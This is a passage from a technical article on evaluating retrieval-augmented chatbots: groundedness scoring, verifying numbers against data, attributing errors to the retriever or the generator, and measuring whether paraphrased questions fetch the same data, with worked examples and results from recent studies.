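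Search didn't always improve the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for 825 of the 1,000 prompts, and its replies to those prompts scored 3.29 for factuality with search and 3.41 without it. GPT-5.3 searched for only 140 prompts, and search raised the factuality of its replies to those from 2.81 to 3.50. The judge's scores were within one point of human ratings in only 67 to 77 percent of cases, so Claude's small drop is weak evidence that search made its replies worse, but search clearly didn't help Claude much.

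### Grounded and wrong

A reply that accurately repeats wrong data gets a perfect groundedness score. In an example from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a BBC article in Hindi put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7 percent, while English shipping reports say 10 to 12 percent. Chatbots that found an English report answered from it, and every claim in such a reply has a source.

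*RAG-Stress* (2026) takes questions that a model answers correctly without retrieval and supplies a passage edited to support a false answer. In one case the right answer was the video game *Tomb Raider* and the edited passage supported *Uncharted*. The model kept the right answer when mildly instructed to use the evidence, but switched when the instructions were strict. Strict instructions raised the share of such switches by 14.0 percentage points in one comparison and 9.7 in another. The usual formula scores the wrong reply as grounded and the right one as ungrounded, so a team that tunes its instructions for groundedness would choose the strict version.

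Checking the claims a second time, against the reference answer or the reference result set, catches these cases. If a claim passes the first check but fails the second, the retrieved data is probably bad. If it fails the first but passes the second, the claim probably came from the model's memory.

### Checking the numbers

Replies written from a database consist largely of numbers, and a program can check those without a judge. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) describes a strict version. The generator has to attach a tag to every number that links it to one value in the data, and a program compares the two. With v the number in the reply and v* the value in the data, it can apply any of four rules:

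- exact: v = v*
- rounded: v and v* are equal after rounding to d decimal places
- unit: v × s = v* for an approved factor s, such as 1,000 for "thousand"
- tolerance: v lies within max(δ, ρ|v*|) of v*, where δ is a fixed margin and ρ a relative one

A number without a tag always counts as unverified. For the branch chatbot, "80 thousand" passes against a stored 80,000 by the unit rule.

Most chatbots don't write tags, so the grader has to find the numbers in ordinary text. *FinSheet-Bench* (2026) does this in three stages. A strict text pattern extracts a number and accepts it if it is within 2.5 percent of the right value. If that fails, a looser pattern accepts any number in the text within 5 percent. A language model judges the remaining answers, such as those that write "four" instead of 4. It had to decide 2,332 of roughly 5,000 answers, or nearly half.

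A 5 percent tolerance is too generous for most of the questions here. It would accept February's 60 for branch B in place of March's 62. In the official statistics example, it would even accept the chatbot's debt figure of 117.1 in place of 123.256, an error of just under 5 percent. Rounding to the precision shown in the reply is safer.

The check also has to connect each number to its label. If the reply swaps two branches' sales, giving 62 for A and 80 for B, both numbers are still in the result set. *MARCH* (2026) does this without tags by having a language model turn every important number in the reply into a question whose only answer is that number, such as "How many thousand did branch A sell in March?" The grader can then answer the question from the result set and compare its answer with the number in the reply.

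Computed numbers may not appear in the result set, so the program has to recalculate them. For example, "Branch B sold 7 thousand more than C" is correct, but no cell contains 7, so the program has to redo the subtraction. It also has to recalculate totals and counts, which are the most likely to be wrong when the generator received only the first ten rows.

### Better data, hardly better answers

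Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko also replaced their retriever with one that looks for messages that complement each other. The share of needed messages that reached the generator rose from 34.9 to 37.9 percent. When they reran the generator on all 108 questions, the share of replies the judge accepted rose from 61.1 to 62.0 percent. That is a gain of one question, with a 95 percent interval from −5.8 to 7.4 percentage points.

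It would be wrong to conclude from this that the data doesn't matter. The new retriever found everything a question needed for 38 questions, only two more than the old one, so there was little for the generator to gain from. Whether the evidence was complete made more difference. Multiplying out the reported shares gives these counts for the new retriever:

| Messages given to the generator | Acceptable replies | Other replies |
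|---|---|---|
| Everything the question needs (38 questions) | 34 (0.895) | 4 |
| Something missing (70 questions) | 50 (0.714) | 20 |

Acceptable replies here include partly correct ones and 35 refusals that the judge considered justified. Questions that are easier to answer may also be easier to retrieve evidence for, so complete evidence may not explain the whole 18-point gap. Even if it did, completing the evidence for two more questions would add less than half an acceptable reply on average, which a test of this size can't detect. The judge also belonged to the same model family as parts of the retriever and could see which messages were the right ones.

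Other comparisons found the same pattern. Pagadala and colleagues let two search agents fetch 20 results per search instead of five. Recall of the right documents rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5, with an interval from −5.0 to 6.0. When the researchers put the right page at the top of the first results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36 to 46 percent of runs. For agents like these, a grader should score the pages they opened as well as those the search listed. Zerhoudi, Kostric and Mitrović (2026), in *Faithful Query Resolution for Conversational Search*, entered five versions of a chatbot in a public evaluation with simulated users. The version with the best retrieval (nDCG of 0.534 over the top five results) got a satisfaction score of 3.614 out of 5, while the one with the worst retrieval (0.469) got the highest score, 3.773. The gap is small, and language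 models gave the scores.

The gap is widest when the chatbot has to act on what it reads. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, built a simulated bank with 698 documents on its products and procedures. An agent handles 97 customer requests and succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the right state. A request needs 18.6 documents on average. Document recall is the share of those that reach the agent at any point, estimated from overlapping text because agents can open parts of files. These are the results, in percent, when the agents searched the files with ordinary computer commands:

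| Model | Document recall | Requests solved | Requests solved with the right documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.4 | 24.7 | 39.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.9 | 20.6 | 36.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7 | 22.4 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.6 | 15.7 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 45.5 | 25.5 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 29.1 | 11.6 | 15.7 |

GPT-5.2 with high reasoning found fewer than half of the needed documents and still solved the most requests. Across the six models, the rank correlation between recall and success (Kendall's tau) is 0.33. Even when given exactly the right documents, the best model failed on 60 percent of requests. When Shi and colleagues put the entire collection into the prompt of the models that could hold it, recall was perfect, but success peaked at about 12 percent. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones would probably solve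 more.

Some failures would not show up in any score for retrieved data. One customer wanted to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the bank rejects increases while a dispute is open. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer gave them. Another customer claimed that the bank had approved all his disputes, and agents credited the money even though they had just seen in the system that one was still under review.

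### Dividing the errors between retriever and generator

The often-repeated figure that retrieval causes over 70 percent of chatbots' errors on news questions comes from Suzgun and colleagues. For 14 days in February 2026, they asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reports in six languages. Of the 12,600 answers, 1,497 were wrong. Three language models sorted the errors into eight types by majority vote:

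| Type of error | Share of errors (%) |
|---|---|
| Found too little or nothing relevant | 38.8 |
| Found a related source with different details | 32.7 |
| Had the right information but gave a malformed response | 9.2 |
| Replaced the evidence with its own reasoning | 8.2 |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5 |
| Misread the right source | 3.3 |
| Confused dates or times | 1.8 |
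| Dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 1.5 |

The first two rows add up to 71.5 percent. All three models agreed on only 54.5 percent of the errors. On 9.4 percent all three disagreed, so a fixed order of priority decided the category. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot's model writes the search queries and picks the sources, so part of the 71.5 percent is due to the model.

The multiple-choice format also affects accuracy, because a chatbot choosing from five options can hardly miscopy a figure and can guess. With search switched off, the chatbots still answered 51 to 61 percent of the questions on US and Canadian news correctly, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. In a one-day test, accuracy fell from 86.9 percent with options to about 71 percent without them. Nobody classified the extra errors, so the earlier figure of 71.5 percent may not hold for the free-text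 replies users normally get.

*Facet-Level Tracing* seems to find the reverse. Retrieval failed on only 7.0 percent of the parts of medical questions and 5.8 percent of those in HotpotQA, far less often than the models overrode good evidence. But those are shares of all parts, including those without errors, while the news figures are shares of errors. The difference in questions probably also explains much of the contrast, because a model can fall back on what it learned about medicine in training but can't have learned what happened this morning.

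The split between retrieval and generator errors also depends on how good the retriever is. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) sorted errors into retrieval failures, reasoning failures and hallucinations for each combination of retriever and generator. With the best retriever, generator errors made up a larger share of the total, probably because far fewer retrieval errors were left. When a team improves its retriever, the generator's share of errors is likely to rise even if the generator hasn't changed.

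Finally, the result depends on the rule for classifying errors. *RAGExplorer* (2026) checks each wrong answer in a fixed order, starting with its format. It then counts the error as a ranking failure if the top results contain less than 70 percent of the needed evidence sentences, and as a cut-off failure if the evidence ranked high enough but didn't reach the generator. It counts the error as the generator's failure to extract the answer only if all the evidence reached the generator. It excludes correct answers at the start, so it never counts those that were right despite wrong data. If the retriever missed a document and the generator would have failed anyway, it counts only the retriever's failure.

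Rerunning a question with the right data supplied shows whether better retrieval would have fixed the answer. In Shi and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 75 percent of requests when it searched for itself and on 60 percent when given the right documents, so retrieval explains about a fifth of its failures. In many of the other failures it had probably also missed a document, and a rule that checks retrieval first would have counted those as retrieval errors. Supplying the data made a larger difference on Pagadala and colleagues' fact-finding questions. Giving the agent the decisive passage raised accuracy by 57 points for Qwen3.5 and by 26 for Nemotron, although each was tested on only about 25 questions.

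If a chatbot has a test set, its developers can diagnose each wrong answer by rerunning the generator once with the reference rows or passages. If the reply becomes correct, the retriever was at fault. If it stays wrong, the generator needs work, whether or not the retriever also failed. One rerun isn't always enough, because the generator's results can vary between attempts. Given the right documents, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 39.7 percent of requests on an average attempt but only 26.8 percent on all four attempts.

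## Measuring whether paraphrased questions fetch the same data

The metrics so far grade the data a chatbot fetches for one wording of a question. But users word the same request differently, and the retriever may return different data each time. For example, three managers might enter "Why did branch F sell so little in March?", "What caused the drop in branch F's March sales?", and "branch F march sales down why". Wordings that ask for the same information form a paraphrase set. A grader can run every wording in the set through the chatbot and compare the retrieved data. This requires no relevance labels or reference answers, because the grader only compares the chatbot's retrieved data across wordings.

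### Overlap between sets of passages

The usual score is the Jaccard overlap, here the passages that two wordings share as a fraction of all the distinct passages they fetched. With more than two wordings, the grader averages the overlap of all pairs. If there are n wordings and R(pᵢ) is the set of passages for wording pᵢ, then

mean overlap = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ over pairs i < j of |R(pᵢ) ∩ R(pⱼ)| / |R(pᵢ) ∪ R(pⱼ)|

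Suppose the retriever returns five numbered passages for each of the managers' wordings:

| Wording | Passages |
|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Y | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| Z | 1, 2, 8, 9, 10 |

X and Y share three of seven distinct passages, so their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. Z shares two of eight distinct passages with X and two of eight with Y, so both overlaps are 1/4. The mean of the three overlaps is 0.31.

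An overlap as low as 0.31 can be harmless. If passage 1 is the closure notice and explains the low sales, all three managers' wordings fetch the explanation. If only passage 4 explains them, the overlap is still 0.31, but only X fetches the explanation. When a reference answer exists, a grader should also count how many wordings of each question fetched a passage that contains it.

Jaccard scores are also lower than many readers would expect. Two lists of five passages with four in common have a score of 4/6, or 0.67. Two lists of equal length with a score of J share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their passages, so a score of 0.31 means they share a little under half.

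Lists of different lengths cause another problem. If X fetches five passages and Y fetches the same five plus 15 others, the overlap is only 5/20, although Y missed nothing that X found. Containment, also called the overlap coefficient, divides by the size of the smaller set instead:

containment = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

Containment is 1 when every item in the smaller set is also in the larger one. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) uses it to compare the web pages that different AI search engines cite for the same prompt. The mean was 0.021, so the low overlap was not caused by some engines citing more pages than others.

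Containment and Jaccard overlap are on different scales, so a gap between them is easy to misread. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) compares the websites cited by the web and app versions of four chatbots. For Doubao and DeepSeek, containment was 0.73 to 0.79, while the Jaccard overlap of equally long lists was 0.55 and 0.51. The paper attributes much of the difference between versions to one citing more sites than the other. But equally long lists with Jaccard overlaps of 0.55 and 0.51 share 71 and 68 percent of their sites, so list length can explain little of the difference.

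A grader also has to decide when two passages count as the same. If X fetches the closure notice and Y fetches the newsletter, the ordinary overlap treats them as different, even though both mention the burst pipe. A "soft" Jaccard overlap counts two texts as a match if their embeddings are close enough. *Beyond Recall* (2026) applies it to ten pairs of systems that store a chatbot's memories. The mean overlap rose only from 0.083 with exact matching to 0.102 when near-duplicates also counted, so the systems were mostly fetching different things. Soft matching can also count different texts as the same, since embeddings barely distinguish notices that differ only in a date.

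### Taking the order into account

Jaccard overlap ignores the order of the passages. This is fine if the generator receives all five in one prompt, but order matters if the chatbot keeps only the top two or shows users a ranked list.

Kendall's tau can compare the order of the passages that two lists share, just as it compares two rankings of chatbots. If X, Y and Z rank their passages as in the table, tau is 1 for every pair of wordings, even though the lists differ in more than half of their passages. With two shared passages, tau can only be 1 or −1, and with fewer it is undefined.

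Rank-biased overlap (RBO), which William Webber, Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel introduced in 2010, accounts for both membership and order. At each depth d, it takes the first d passages of both lists and computes A(d), the number they share divided by d. It then averages these values with weights that shrink as d grows. For lists of k passages, one version is

RBO = Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × A(d) / Σ pᵈ⁻¹, with both sums running from d = 1 to k

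The parameter p is between 0 and 1, and a lower p puts more weight on the top of the list. The original definition covers lists of any length, so it uses an infinite sum and a factor of (1 − p) in place of the division.

For X and Z, the values of A(d) are 1, 1, 2/3, 2/4 and 2/5. With p = 0.9, their RBO is 0.75, and the mean RBO over the three pairs of wordings is 0.80. If both had ranked the shared passages last, with X returning 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and Z returning 10, 9, 8, 2, 1, their RBO would be 0.11, but their Jaccard overlap would still be 0.25.

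Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, used all three kinds of score to compare search results before and after a collection grew. They ran 100 questions over about 7,920 documents, kept the top 50 results for each, then added about 1,980 documents and ran the questions again. Across three types of search index, the new lists contained 79 to 81 percent of the documents in the old lists, RBO was about 0.73 and tau was exactly 1.

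The perfect tau, which Wang and colleagues call their most striking result, is what one should expect. Adding a document doesn't change the distance between a question and the documents already in the collection, so those that remain in the list keep their order. The 80 percent is unsurprising too, since a fifth of the enlarged collection was new. A high tau alone is therefore weak evidence that two searches fetched the same data.

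Changing the embedding model had a much larger effect. When three widely used models searched the same 5,000 documents, any two of them shared only 43 to 54 percent of their top 50 results, and tau for the shared documents was 0.32 to 0.38.

### Comparing database results

For a chatbot that queries a database, the simplest score is the share of wording pairs whose queries return the same result set:

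agreement = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ over pairs i < j of 1[f(Qᵢ, D) = f(Qⱼ, D)]

Qᵢ is the query the chatbot writes for wording i, and f(Qᵢ, D) is its result on database D. Comparing the results for two wordings is the same as measuring execution accuracy with one wording's query as the reference, so the grader must also decide how to treat extra columns, repeated rows and row order.

Suppose we ask a chatbot, in three different wordings, which branches sold more than 50 units in March. For two of the wordings its queries return branches A, B, C and D, but for the third it looks up February and returns A, B, C, E and F. One of the three pairs of results matches exactly, so agreement is 1/3. Jaccard overlap of the branch names gives partial credit for shared branches. It is 1 for the matching pair and 3/6 for each of the others, or 0.67 on average. For a chatbot that returns a single total, only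 equality makes sense.

Different queries can return the same rows, so comparing the text of the queries would be a mistake. In *SQLStructEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven models each write ten queries for each of the 1,034 questions in Spider's development set. After they standardised details such as spacing and table aliases, GPT-5-mini's queries had an average of 1.9 different structures per question. Only 20 percent of its queries had the same structure as the reference query, and the highest share for any model was 39 percent. To count singers by country, for example, a model may count rows in one attempt and singer IDs in another, and both give the right numbers. Rewording a question also changed the structure a model used most often, but that doesn't by itself mean the data changed.

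Rewording a question sometimes changes the data retrieved. *SPENCE* (2026) shows the queries a language model wrote for different wordings of a BIRD question about the average number of schools opened per month in Alameda County in 1980. Three of these queries would not return the same number, because one divides a count by 12, another returns a plain count, and the third averages the opening dates, which is meaningless.

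A team that has reference queries could instead report what Dave and colleagues describe as the robustness gap, the drop in execution accuracy from the original questions to their paraphrases. Unlike agreement, this gap can look perfect even when the two wordings often return different data. Suppose a chatbot gets questions 1 to 7 of ten right in their original wording, and questions 4 to 10 right when reworded. Accuracy is 70 percent both times, so the gap is zero, but the two wordings return the same result for only four questions. For the other six, whether a user gets the right data depends on the phrasing.

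### Separating the retriever from the generator

If paraphrases lead to different replies, either the retriever fetched different passages or the generator responded to the wording. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), by researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland, separates these causes by holding the passages fixed. It also introduces Con-RAG, a method for training generators to answer more consistently.

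The researchers used six public question sets. TriviaQA and HotpotQA have short factual answers, 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki) and MuSiQue require several facts, and ELI5 and Natural Questions need longer replies. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the paraphrases, five per question in the evaluation. An embedding-based retriever fetched five Wikipedia passages for each wording, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers with random sampling switched off. They then measured three things:

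1. Retriever consistency is the mean Jaccard overlap of the passages.
2. Generator consistency is the share of answer pairs that agree when every wording comes with the same passages, those fetched for the original question.
3. End-to-end consistency is the share of answer pairs that agree when each wording comes with its own passages.

An LLM judge decided whether two answers agreed. The researchers also compared answers with BLEU, which gave only 8.6 percent end-to-end on ELI5, where the judge gave 62.8, because long answers rarely repeat each other's words. These are the results with the judge, in percent:

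| Question set | Passage overlap | Answers agree, same passages | Answers agree, own passages | Disagreement removed by fixing the passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5 | 88.5 | 77.8 | 48 |
| HotpotQA | 46.0 | 71.9 | 62.5 | 25 |
| 2Wiki | 52.4 | 76.4 | 65.5 | 32 |
| MuSiQue | 36.6 | 69.7 | 48.2 | 42 |
| ELI5 | 27.1 | 74.2 | 62.8 | 31 |
| Natural Questions | 38.9 | 68.2 | 53.2 | 32 |

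The last column is calculated from the two before it. On TriviaQA, for instance, 22.2 percent of answer pairs disagree when each wording has its own passages and 11.5 percent disagree when the wordings share the same passages, a 48 percent reduction. At least half of the disagreement remains on every set, so improving the retriever alone would not make the replies consistent.

The passage overlap ranges from 27.1 to 52.4 percent, so two paraphrases share roughly two to three and a half of their five passages. Higher overlap doesn't necessarily mean more consistent answers. TriviaQA has a much lower overlap than 2Wiki, but its answers agree more often (77.8 percent against 65.5). Across the six sets, Kendall's tau between overlap and end-to-end consistency is only 0.07.

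TriviaQA's 12-point lead over 2Wiki comes entirely from the generator, since the lead is the same when the passages are fixed. One likely reason is that language models can answer many TriviaQA questions from memory, as Zhang and colleagues found, so the retrieved passages matter less. Differences in overlap between question sets therefore mostly reflect the questions.

Within one question set, the overlap matters a lot. The researchers sorted the Natural Questions by passage overlap and got these results, in percent:

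| Passage overlap | Share of questions | Answers agree, same passages | Answers agree, own passages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 31 | 67.0 | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 45 | 68.4 | 54.0 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 24 | 69.2 | 64.9 | 4.3 |

When the passages are fixed, the answers agree about equally often in all three groups. The different passages therefore probably caused the 25.5-point gap, since the low-overlap questions are not simply harder to answer consistently.

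Accuracy, in contrast, changed little. On every set, accuracy on the paraphrases was within 2.7 points of accuracy on the original wordings, and the largest drop was on ELI5, from 74.0 to 71.3 percent. Giving all paraphrases the same passages raised accuracy on three sets and lowered it on the other three. The accuracies for the original questions are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions per set, so differences this small could be chance. Average accuracy can also stay stable while some wordings gain the right answer and others lose it, a change that the robustness gap also hides.

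Consistent answers don't prove that the retriever is stable. Training the generator with Con-RAG raised end-to-end consistency on TriviaQA from 77.8 to 91.3 percent, although the method doesn't change the retriever. Paraphrased questions still fetched different passages, and a grader who looked only at the answers would not have noticed. Consistent answers can also be wrong, since a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to every wording.

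### When a wording triggers no search

All the paraphrases in that study went through the retriever, but in some chatbots the language model first decides whether to search, and the wording can affect that decision. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two human-written rewordings of each of 600 questions. The rewordings reversed a Qwen model's decision on whether to search in up to 55 percent of cases, depending on the question set.

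If one wording fetches passages and the other fetches none, their Jaccard overlap is 0. If neither fetches anything, the overlap is 0/0, which is undefined. Counting that as perfect agreement would reward a chatbot for never searching. It is better to report how often the wordings led to the same decision about whether to search, and to compute overlap only for pairs in which both searched.

The number of searches varies too. Jang and colleagues measure the change relative to the original wording:

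relative change = |cᵥ − c₀| / max(1, c₀)

where c₀ is the number of searches for the original question and cᵥ is the number for the reworded one. With QwQ-32B writing its own search queries for 2Wiki questions, the average change was 0.78 to 0.88, depending on the type of rewording. A question that originally took five searches would on that scale take about one or nine.

Accuracy also fell much further than in the Con-RAG experiments. In the same set-up, spelling errors cut it from 63.4 to 50.6 percent. With an embedding-based retriever in place of keyword search, accuracy fell from 59.2 percent on the original questions to 43.4 percent on the human rewordings. The two studies used different models and retrievers, but the kind of rewording probably matters too. Llama's paraphrases were clean sentences, while people make typing errors and sometimes change the meaning. A grader therefore has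 to check the paraphrases before attributing errors to the chatbot.

### Repeating the identical question

A chatbot may fetch different data even when the words are the same. Copilot, for example, gave wrong GDP figures for 1973 and then the right ones on a second run of the same prompt. If a grader runs each wording only once, this run-to-run variation looks like sensitivity to wording. The control is to repeat each wording several times and compare two averages:

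effect of wording = mean overlap between runs of the same wording − mean overlap between runs of different wordings

Running three wordings of a question three times each gives nine runs, or 36 pairs of runs. Nine pairs have the same wording, and 27 have different wordings. If the mean overlap is 0.60 for the same-wording pairs and 0.45 for the others, rewording lowered the overlap by 0.15. Without the same-wording pairs as a control, a grader would probably attribute the whole gap between 0.45 and 1 to the wording.

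A plain embedding search may not need repeated runs of the same question. Wang and colleagues built each search index five times from the same stored embeddings, with fixed random seeds, and ran the same questions on each build. The rate of exactly matching lists, the Jaccard overlap and Kendall's tau were all 1.00 for every type of index, on one machine and on a cluster of four. The three embedding models tested also produced identical embeddings on repeated runs. With a retriever like this, and a collection that doesn't change between runs, any overlap below 1 between paraphrases comes from the wording.

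Live web search is much less stable. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, gave two models with web search 50 buying questions, along the lines of "best CRM" (software for managing customers). They repeated each question 30 times within a day and computed the Jaccard overlap of the websites that the searches returned:

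| Model | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

An overlap of 0.45 between two wordings would be normal variation for GPT-5.4-mini, but would indicate a real effect of the wording for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comparison counts websites, so the overlap of individual pages was probably lower.

Jack and colleagues also reworded questions, but compared the brands that the models recommended, not the websites they retrieved. Simple rewordings, such as "top CRM" for "best CRM", gave an overlap of 0.288, compared with 0.50 to 0.61 for repeats of the same prompt. This is good evidence that wording affects the recommendations, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the search, because the models could also have picked different brands from the same pages. The rewordings also came from a separate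 set of about 20 questions, so a fairer control would repeat those questions.

The order of the runs also matters. If a grader runs all of X in the morning and all of Y in the afternoon, changes in the results caused by documents the company adds at lunchtime will look like an effect of wording. Mixing the runs, as Jack and colleagues did in their repeat test, spreads such changes evenly across X and Y.

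### The same data in a differently organised database

The same comparison works for other changes that shouldn't affect the result. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande, 2026) keeps the question and the data fixed and varies the schema, the way a database divides its data into tables and columns. For example, a social media company can keep all its accounts in one table with a column for the account type, or put streamers and subscribers in separate tables.

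They built ten schemas for a social media database and ten for a retail database, filled each group with the same data, and wrote 15 questions for each database. Four language models wrote a query for every combination of question and schema. For schemas i and j, the score is the share of questions with equal results:

agreement(i, j) = (1/15) × Σ over questions q of 1[R(i, q) = R(j, q)]

R(i, q) is the result for question q on schema i. Before comparing, the researchers sorted the rows and converted all values to text. They also told the models to return only IDs unless the question asked for other columns, because otherwise the choice of columns caused too many mismatches. These are the average agreements over all pairs of different schemas, in percent:

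| Model family | Social media | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6 | 88.7 |
| Claude | 67.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT | 43.6 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek | 33.9 | 47.4 |

The retail test used newer models and clearer questions, which probably explains its higher scores. When the models also received a description of the data and of how each schema represented it, about 10 percent of the retail comparisons still disagreed.

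Pairwise agreement falls quickly when even one schema returns a different result. If nine of the ten schemas return the same result for a question, only 36 of the 45 pairs match, or 80 percent. If the schemas split five against five, 20 pairs match, or 44 percent. Gemini's 81.6 percent could therefore mean about one differing result per question.

Some mismatches are easy to trace. When Gemini was asked which streamers had hosted the most live streams, its top result for one schema was a blank ID with 2,000 streams. That schema stored live streams in the same table as other live content, which had no host, and the query didn't filter out the other content. In another case, a query for one schema included only streamers when the question asked about all content creators, so it returned 1,480 rows instead of 2,843.

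Some of the disagreement may come from variation between runs rather than from the schemas. On one question, DeepSeek wrote a correct query for one schema and a wrong one for another, although the tables it needed had the same structure in both. The researchers didn't ask a model the same question twice on the same schema, and their comparison of each schema with itself reuses a single result, so it can't measure this variation. The repeats described above would have shown how much of the disagreement it explains.

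Equal results don't prove that the queries were right, because Kanchinadam and colleagues had no reference queries and two wrong queries can return the same rows. They therefore treat their rates of disagreement as a lower bound on how often the queries are really inconsistent. A company that reorganises its database could run a simple check by asking its old questions again and comparing the results with the saved ones. Both versions of the database would need to hold the same data, since new sales would also change the results.

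### When low overlap is the goal

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC-RAG*, use the same mean Jaccard overlap but want it to be low. Their system splits a question into several sub-queries and runs them at the same time. If two sub-queries fetch the same documents, one of the searches is wasted. For the question about branch F, one sub-query might be about what happened to the shop and another about who handled its online orders.

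They trained the part that writes the sub-queries to find more of the documents needed for the answer. The training didn't directly reward sub-queries for fetching different documents, but the overlap fell by up to 27.4 percent, with the largest drop on Natural Questions. Recall on that set rose by 36.1 percent with the smaller of their two models. Low overlap alone doesn't show that sub-queries are good, since ones that fetch random documents also barely overlap.

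If a chatbot splits questions into sub-queries, the grader should combine the passages fetched by each wording's sub-queries before comparing wordings. Suppose wording X's two sub-queries fetch passages {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and wording Y's fetch {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Any sub-query from X has a Jaccard overlap of 1/3 with any from Y, but both wordings give the generator the same four passages, so the overlap of the combined sets is 1.

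## Checking the paraphrases and reading the consistency score

A consistency score counts every difference between the results for two wordings against the chatbot, which is fair only if both wordings mean the same thing. Suppose a paraphrase set for the branch question has four wordings. Three ask which branches sold more than 50 in March, and the fourth is "What shops had March sales of around 50 or more?" A careful chatbot returns A, B, C and D for the first three and adds E, which sold 48, for the fourth. Each answer fits its question, but only three of the six pairs of wordings return the same result set, so agreement is 0.5, and one answer in four is marked wrong when scored against the original reference query.

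A false match can also hide a faulty paraphrase. "At least 50" and "more than 50" return the same rows here because no branch sold exactly 50 in March.

### Building the set

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, built paraphrase sets for four public collections of questions: SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, which test factual knowledge, and GSM8K and MATH-500, which contain maths problems. They worked in four steps:

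1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites each question several times. Each request includes one instruction, such as reordering the clauses, using synonyms, or adopting a formal or casual tone.
2. A program removes near-copies. It counts the words that the rewording shares with the original, divides by the length of the shorter text, and keeps the rewording only if the result is below 0.8.
3. GPT-4.1-mini, now as an LLM judge, decides whether the two questions ask for exactly the same information.
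4. A smaller model checks entailment, meaning whether one text follows from the other, in both directions. Each direction has to reach a score of 0.75.

Step 2 would drop "Which branches sold more than 50 during March?" because it shares seven of its eight words with the version that has "in March". Step 4 is meant to catch rewordings like "around 50 or more". A branch that sold more than 50 also sold around 50 or more, so a one-way check could accept the rewording. But a branch that sold around 50 or more may not have sold more than 50, so the two-way check should reject it.

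Five people then judged about 1,250 pairs of questions. They agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4 percent of the pairs from GSM8K, 94.6 percent from MATH-500, 96.9 percent from SimpleQA and 98.0 percent from TruthfulQA.

These rates are less reassuring for a whole set of rewordings than for a single pair. The GSM8K questions had 8.44 rewordings each on average. If every disagreement was a faulty rewording that the checks had missed, and these were spread at random, about half of the sets would contain at least one (1 − 0.924^8.44 = 0.49). At 98 percent agreement, 16 percent of sets would. One faulty rewording is enough to produce a conflict, so a team with 50 test questions should probably read all 400 or so rewordings itself.

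The near-copy filter also has a drawback, since it removes many rewordings that differ by one word or a typing error. Spelling errors mattered in Jang and colleagues' tests, so it makes sense to keep such variants as a separate group.

### How often the answers change

Faghih and colleagues compared answers, not fetched data, but their measures work for both. Take four questions, each with an original wording and three rewordings:

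| Question | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | wrong | right |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | right | right | right | right | right |

Accuracy is 75 percent both on the original wordings and by majority, which hides the changes just as a robustness gap of zero can. Four other measures bring them out:

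- The mismatch rate is the share of questions where the majority answer differs from the answer to the original wording. Here it is 2/4.
- The share of sets with conflicting answers is 3/4.
- The share of questions answered correctly on any wording is 4/4.
- The share answered correctly on all wordings is 1/4.

The comparison labels answers to factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong answers count as agreement, which can hide a lot of inconsistency. When Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model in the study, answered GSM8K questions, the most common label covered 84.0 percent of the wordings, but the most common numerical answer covered only 66.7 percent.

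Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, with random sampling switched off. Average accuracy over all wordings was usually within five points of accuracy on the originals, and never more than 7.3 points away, but the mismatch rate reached 23 percent. GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA show how accuracy can stay nearly the same while individual answers change. Its majority answers were right 0.1 points more often than its original answers. But the majority answer was wrong for 11.3 percent of the questions the model had first answered correctly (about 4.3 percent of all questions) and right for 7.2 percent of the others (about 4.4 percent of all questions).

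These are the results for five of the models on TruthfulQA, in percent:

| Model | Correct on the original | Mismatch rate | Sets with conflicting answers | Correct on any wording | Correct on all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 9.1 | 30 | 85.7 | 58.5 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2 | 13.7 | 35 | 75.5 | 44.1 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 16.4 | 38 | 72.2 | 40.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 16.5 | 46 | 69.0 | 29.8 |
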